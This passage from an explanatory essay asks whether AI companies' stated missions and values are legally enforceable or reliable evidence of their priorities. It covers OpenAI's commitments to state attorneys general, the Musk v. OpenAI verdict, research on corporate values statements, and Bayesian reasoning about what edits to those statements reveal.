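- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
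- The committee's chair may not be a director of the Group, but may attend its board meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the Group's board.
- OpenAI must give the Attorney General advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

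California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, obtained similar terms, along with a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission goes further than the balancing Anthropic describes to its investors. If a safety precaution would cost OpenAI a billion dollars, its directors are not supposed to consider the cost to stockholders, though they may consider the good an earlier release would do for humanity. The committee's power to halt a release is more concrete because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a sentence, but the committee has to be willing to use it.

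These conditions also limit what OpenAI could change by quietly editing its mission statement. OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission in its tax return three weeks after agreeing to the conditions, but that edit did not change any of them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose as a private citizen. The first version of his lawsuit, in February 2024, relied on a "founding agreement" that he said was recorded in the 2015 certificate, among other places, and quoted the certificate's lines on open source and private gain. OpenAI answered with old emails, including one from 2016 in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that everyone should benefit from the science but that it was fine not to share it, and Musk agreed.

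Musk withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court. By the trial in spring 2026, the case had become about charity. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning the nonprofit into a business that enriched them. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said "You can't steal a charity", according to the Daily Journal. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos.

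Musk used the mission as a description of what the donations were for. That is a better legal use of such wording than treating it as a promise to the public, because a court can ask what a particular donor gave and on what terms. OpenAI disputed Musk's account of those terms. It said he had never really treated it as an independent nonprofit, and cited a 2017 request for its staff to help fix Tesla's self-driving program.

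On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding who was right. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explains that the jurors thought Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She dismissed the claims "as untimely" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Musk said he would appeal anyway.

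The verdict was about a time limit, so OpenAI won without any ruling on whether it had kept to its purpose. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* makes this point and takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits.

The time limit for suing is a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI moved away from its 2015 purpose over several years, through a restated certificate, a for-profit arm and a series of tax returns. A donor who sues when the wording first changes has little conduct to complain about, but a donor who waits until the conduct is unmistakable may be told that the warning signs were public years earlier. A court could even treat a reworded mission in a tax return as one of those signs, although few donors read tax returns.

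### Who can sue over each text

The table sets out the position for each kind of text, leaving aside unusual cases.

| Text | Who can go to court |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit's purpose clause (OpenAI Foundation) | State attorneys general; sometimes a director, and in narrow circumstances a donor |
| A Delaware company's public benefit clause (Anthropic, OpenAI Group) | Stockholders who together own 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
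| A Nevada benefit purpose (xAI until 2024) | The company, its directors and certain shareholders |
| OpenAI's 2025 commitments to Delaware and California | The two attorneys general |
| A mission statement in a prospectus | Investors and the federal securities regulator, if it misled investors about something important |
| Core values, principles and mission statements on a website | Usually nobody, though officials can act on a specific false claim to consumers |
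| A safety framework covered by California's SB 53 | California's Attorney General |

The $2 million rule makes a large difference for very valuable companies. Stockholders in a private company worth $1 trillion need shares worth $20 billion before they can sue over its public benefit. Once the company is listed, they need only $2 million in shares, which a pension fund or many wealthy individuals could own. If Anthropic sells shares to the public as planned, many more stockholders could therefore sue to enforce its purpose clause.

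Stockholders who sue to enforce a purpose clause would struggle to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Stockholders may also prefer profit to the stated purpose, and no one else can sue, even though Anthropic and OpenAI Group both name humanity as the beneficiary.

SpaceX has made it even harder for shareholders to sue. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, its bylaws prevent them from suing as a class and send some claims to private arbitration. A small investor who felt misled about the company's mission would have to bring a case alone, which would usually cost more than the shares were worth.

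### Why courts rarely enforce stated values

When investors sue over a company's stated values, US courts often dismiss the statements as puffery, meaning talk so general that no sensible person would rely on it. A court has very little to measure a statement like "We are committed to safe, beneficial AI" against when deciding whether it is false. Nearly every company makes such claims, and judges are also reluctant to punish a company because its staff fail to meet the high standards it announced.

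In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled against Hewlett-Packard shareholders who argued that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it. The court reasoned that such a code sets out aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone follows it. Goldman Sachs investors pursued a suit for more than a decade over statements such as "Our clients' interests always come first". An appeals court ended their class action in 2023 because the statements were too generic to connect to the specific misconduct that later hurt the share price.

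Google put "Don't be evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, and Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. The 2018 list of AI applications Google would not pursue was much more specific, but it was still a policy, which a company may change. The list would have become a legal problem mainly if Google had built weapons while still telling customers or investors that it didn't. It would be legally safer to delete the list before taking on such work. Any company therefore has a reason to remove a firm commitment early, even if it has no plans to break it.

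California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers safety frameworks and changes to them. A large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law lets developers weaken their frameworks and doesn't require the justification to be a good one, but it does put the change and the reasons on record. There was no such record when OpenAI dropped "Thoughtful" from its careers page or when xAI dropped its benefit corporation status.

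SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The rule covers statements outside the framework, so it might apply to a specific enough claim on a values page. It could cover a claim that a company tests every model for its ability to help build biological weapons, but a promise to develop AI "responsibly", the word Anthropic uses in its legal purpose, is almost certainly too vague.

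## Research on whether stated values match what companies do

US courts usually treat statements of corporate values as too vague for anyone to rely on. Researchers have tested a similar idea by asking whether companies that advertise a value practise it more than companies that don't, and two large comparisons found almost no connection. Research on financial filings gives more reason to study wording, because edits to those documents have often come before bad news.

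### Values lists and what employees say

For *The Value of Corporate Values*, the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) read the websites of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between June and October 2011. They found that 85% listed some corporate values. They sorted the 50 most common values into nine groups, so honesty, ethics and accountability all counted as integrity. Innovation was on 80% of the websites, and integrity and respect were each on about 70%.

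For 197 of these companies, the economists also had employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Employees rated 58 statements about their workplace from 1 to 5, and the economists averaged the relevant answers into a score for each value. The correlation between advertising integrity and the integrity score was -0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Teamwork had the strongest correlation, at 0.12, so advertising it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in teamwork scores. Managers' scores matched the values advertised on company websites no better than other employees' scores did.

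In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) mainly test whether stated values are related to a company's performance, rather than whether the company acts on them. They conclude that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant" to performance. In a 2013 version, they found no detectable link between advertising integrity and profitability, stock market valuation or the number of class actions against a company. But "irrelevant" is a little too strong, because among the 106 companies with customer satisfaction scores, those that advertised integrity scored about three points higher on a 100-point scale.

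Employees' opinions of their managers were much more informative. When employees' agreement with the survey statement "Management's actions match its words" was one standard deviation higher, a listed company's market value relative to its assets was 0.19 to 0.47 standard deviations higher. The figure depended on how Guiso and colleagues corrected for contented employees' tendency to rate everything highly. They caution that this doesn't prove that integrity causes success.

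In the same study, employees rated management's integrity lower at listed companies than at similar private ones. This could matter for Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public. But only two companies in the data had surveys from both before and after going public. Integrity ratings fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other, so the study doesn't establish whether going public caused the difference.

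The second comparison used anonymous employee reviews from Glassdoor, a jobs website. For *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies*, Sull, Sull and Chamberlain (2019) turned 1.2 million reviews into scores for nine common values. They built a dictionary of phrases related to the values, because reviewers often discussed a value without naming it. Nearly 80,000 reviewers discussed integrity, for example, but fewer than 5,000 used the word. Others wrote about "shady" bosses or cutting corners. The researchers checked samples by hand and measured how often and how positively each company's staff discussed each value.

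MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Leaders Champion Culture* reports how companies' official values compare with employee reviews. Of nearly 700 large companies, more than eight in ten published core values, and there was "virtually no correlation" between the values a company emphasised and how highly employees rated it on them. Only a handful of companies consistently did well on the values they advertised.

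Glassdoor reviewers choose to write reviews, and on average they made up only about 4% of a company's workforce. Sull and colleagues reduced one bias by dropping months with suspicious surges of positive reviews. They also had a stake in the method, since Chamberlain was Glassdoor's chief economist and the other two had founded a company that studies corporate culture. But Guiso and colleagues got much the same result from random samples of different employees, who were asked different questions, so Glassdoor's biases are unlikely to explain the result.

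Guiso and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation, so values lists do reflect something about the business. They also suggest that a very cooperative company might not mention cooperation because its customers don't care about it. Their test would have struggled to detect a modest relationship. Companies had to apply to take part in the survey, so bad employers were probably scarce, and 73% of the matched companies advertised integrity, leaving few that didn't for comparison.

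Neither study tested the kind of safety that AI developers promise. Guiso and colleagues grouped safety with health, flexibility and work-life balance, and measured it with statements such as "This is a physically safe place to work". Sull and colleagues didn't include safety among their nine values. Employees are good judges of whether their managers are honest with them, but most are less able to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

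Even so, the results give reason not to infer much from a common word like "responsible" or "collaborative". They also support giving weight to what staff say. In the years before regulators revealed that Wells Fargo had opened more than two million accounts without customers' permission, its employees were nearly twice as likely as those at other large banks to discuss integrity on Glassdoor, and half as likely to discuss their bank's ethics positively. Jan Leike's statement about safety at OpenAI is the same kind of evidence, though from one person.

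### Edits to financial reports

Both of these studies compared different companies at about the same time. Even if values lists are a poor guide to how companies differ, a change to one company's list could still be informative. The best evidence that edits matter comes from *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), which examined the annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies must file.

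Companies usually write these reports by updating the previous one where needed. Cohen and colleagues measured how similar each report was to the company's earlier one to separate "changers" from "nonchangers". They then calculated the return from buying shares in the nonchangers and betting against the changers. The best version of this strategy earned 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what standard risk models would predict.

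Changes in the annual reports also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Share prices did not react when the companies published the reports, which Cohen and colleagues take to mean that investors weren't paying attention. Anyone could have found the changes by comparing two public documents, but share prices took months to reflect them.

The 22% figure probably overstates what an investor would earn today. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) found that published predictors of share returns kept only about half their predictive power after the period originally studied. If *Lazy Prices* is typical, its best strategy would now earn closer to 11% a year. That would still be a large effect, and the decline doesn't affect the separate finding about profits and bankruptcies.

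This supports comparing versions of a company's texts, as Willison did with OpenAI's tax returns. An edit can contain news that the company hasn't announced, and nobody may notice for a long time. But the finding is an average over a very large number of reports. Many companies that changed their wording must have done well, so a single edit isn't a reliable warning.

Edits to these reports are also informative because listed companies have to file them and disclose significant risks in them. As Harvard Magazine (2019) explains, investors can sue if a company leaves out a problem it could have foreseen, so companies have a strong incentive to include even small details. If a drug company learns that a regulator may reject its main product, for example, its lawyers will want the risk in the next report even if its managers would rather not mention it. This reason applies only weakly to most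 of the texts in which AI developers state their values.

A company does not have to update its careers page when its priorities change. It can leave an outdated value there for years, or rewrite the whole page just because it has hired a new head of recruitment. Both weaken the link between changes in wording and changes in the company, which *Lazy Prices* relies on.

OpenAI's tax return falls somewhere in between, because the law requires it but investors don't rely on it to value the company. The closest match among the known cases is the sentence on diversity that Alphabet dropped from its annual report in February 2025, since Cohen and colleagues studied annual reports. But their results concern financial performance, so they can't show whether Alphabet's commitment to diversity had changed.

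### The Business Roundtable's pledge

Companies sometimes change their stated purpose publicly. On 19 August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, released a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. Since 1997 the association had said that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed to lead their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders (Business Roundtable, 2019).

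In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) reviewed governance documents from more than 130 listed US companies whose chief executives had signed this pledge, to see whether the companies had changed them to match. Many had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but they generally added nothing that improved the position of employees or other stakeholders, and most kept language that put shareholders first.

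Shareholders submitted more than 40 proposals asking companies to put the statement into practice. Most of the companies replied that signing it did not require the proposed changes, and none accepted that it did. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show.

Defenders of the pledge can answer that no changes were needed because the companies already behaved this way. The signatories said something close to this in Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), where they wrote that the old language "does not accurately describe" how they tried every day to create value for all their stakeholders. They also argued that there was no real conflict because shareholders' long-term interests were "inseparable" from everyone else's. On this view, the association was correcting an outdated text, and nobody had promised the change that Bebchuk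 and Tallarita were looking for.

This reply is reasonable, but if the chief executives thought that putting shareholders first misdescribed their companies, they had a good reason to remove similar language from their own guidelines, and most of the companies kept it. The association had also presented the statement as a commitment and a move away from shareholder primacy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only described existing practice.

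Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence also has limits. They studied documents, but a company could raise wages or treat its suppliers better without amending its guidelines. Their study period also ended only about 16 months after the pledge. Settling the dispute would require comparing how signatories and similar companies treated their workers, customers and suppliers before and after 2019.

Their method is useful for studying AI developers, though. When a company announces a new purpose, outsiders can check whether it has also changed the documents that bind it. For example, OpenAI features Altman's five principles of April 2026 prominently in what it tells policymakers, but its agreement with Delaware still refers to the Charter.

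### How much one edit should change your mind

None of this research gives the probability that a particular edit reflects a change in priorities. But a calculation with invented numbers can show what that probability depends on.

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that safety has become a lower priority at a company. You then learn that the company has deleted a sentence about safety from its website. You estimate a 60% chance that it would make this edit if safety had become a lower priority, and a 30% chance if it hadn't, perhaps as part of a site redesign.

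In a hypothetical group of 100 companies in this position, safety has become a lower priority at 30, and 18 of those make the edit (60% of 30). Nothing has changed at the other 70, but 21 of them make the edit anyway (30% of 70). Safety has therefore become a lower priority at 18 of the 39 companies that make the edit, or about 46%. Seeing the edit should raise your estimate that safety has become a lower priority from 30% to 46%, but it's still slightly more likely than not that nothing has changed.

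The result depends heavily on how often companies make such edits for innocent reasons. The table varies that rate and keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Chance of the edit if priorities have not changed | Estimate after seeing the edit |
|---|---|
| 60% | 30% |
| 45% | 36% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 5% | 84% |

In the top row, the company is just as likely to make the edit either way, so you learn nothing from it. Routine rewrites are roughly like this. OpenAI revised its careers page at least three times in less than a year, so news of another change to the page should barely have affected anyone's view of the company.

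The lower rows apply to edits that are hard to explain as routine, such as Google's changes to a few particular words on its Responsible AI team's page. But the calculation applies only to the claim you started with, and Google's edit was much better evidence that someone wanted to avoid those words than that the team's research had changed.

How precisely you describe the edit also matters. Under almost any theory, OpenAI was likely to rewrite its values, but less likely to remove its only line about considering consequences. Any edit can look improbable if you describe it in enough detail, so the fair comparison is how much more likely that exact edit would be if priorities had changed than if they had not.

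Several edits can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. If the company in the example made a second edit for unrelated reasons, and the same probabilities applied, the estimate would rise from 46% to 63%. If its lawyers had updated both texts during one restructuring, the second edit would add almost no evidence.

An unchanged mission statement is usually weak evidence that a company hasn't downgraded safety. In the original example, finding the sentence unchanged lowers the chance of a downgrade from 30% to 20%. But a company that has downgraded safety may leave the words in place because deleting them could attract attention. If such a company would make the edit only 10% of the time, and other companies 5% of the time, finding the sentence unchanged lowers the estimate only from 30% to 29%. OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024 while its latest tax return still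 contained the word "safely".

### The edits that nobody counts

The example so far assumes that you chose a sentence in advance and then checked whether it had changed. In practice, people usually hear about an edit because a watchdog or reporter searched many texts and found something alarming, which makes the edit weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a company has 20 public texts, and each has a 5% chance of being edited in an alarming-looking way in a given year if the company's priorities haven't changed, and a 10% chance if they have. An edit to a text chosen in advance would raise the estimated probability that priorities have changed from 30% to 46%, as before, because it is twice as likely if they have. But someone who searches all 20 texts has a 64% chance of finding at least one alarming edit if priorities haven't changed, and an 88% chance if they have, assuming the edits are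 independent. Learning only that they found one should therefore raise the estimate from 30% to just 37%.

The total number of alarming edits would be more informative. A company would average one a year if its priorities hadn't changed and two if they had. But this comparison requires knowing how many texts people searched and everything they found, and news reports rarely include either.

Reporters also have little reason to cover additions. OpenAI's removals of "Thoughtful" and "safely" made the news, but few people noticed when it earlier added "safely" or later added a value about humility.

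The bias also runs the other way, however, because watchers miss serious changes in documents that few people read. They took more than a year to notice that xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation. The known cases may therefore overstate the share of edits that weaken a commitment and understate their number.

Cohen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the complete history of companies' regular filings, including the unremarkable ones. No equivalent study of AI developers' statements of mission and values appears to exist. A researcher could do one by choosing a fixed set of pages at each company, collecting every archived version, and recording all the edits. People who didn't know which company had written a text could then judge whether each edit strengthened a commitment, weakened it or left it the same.

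Measuring what the companies did afterwards would be harder. *Lazy Prices* could use share prices and profits, which exist for every listed company and mean the same thing at each. There is no standard measure of how seriously an AI developer takes safety. There are also only a few leading developers to compare, so even a careful study might struggle to separate the effect of a change in priorities from the effects of other events in the industry at the time.
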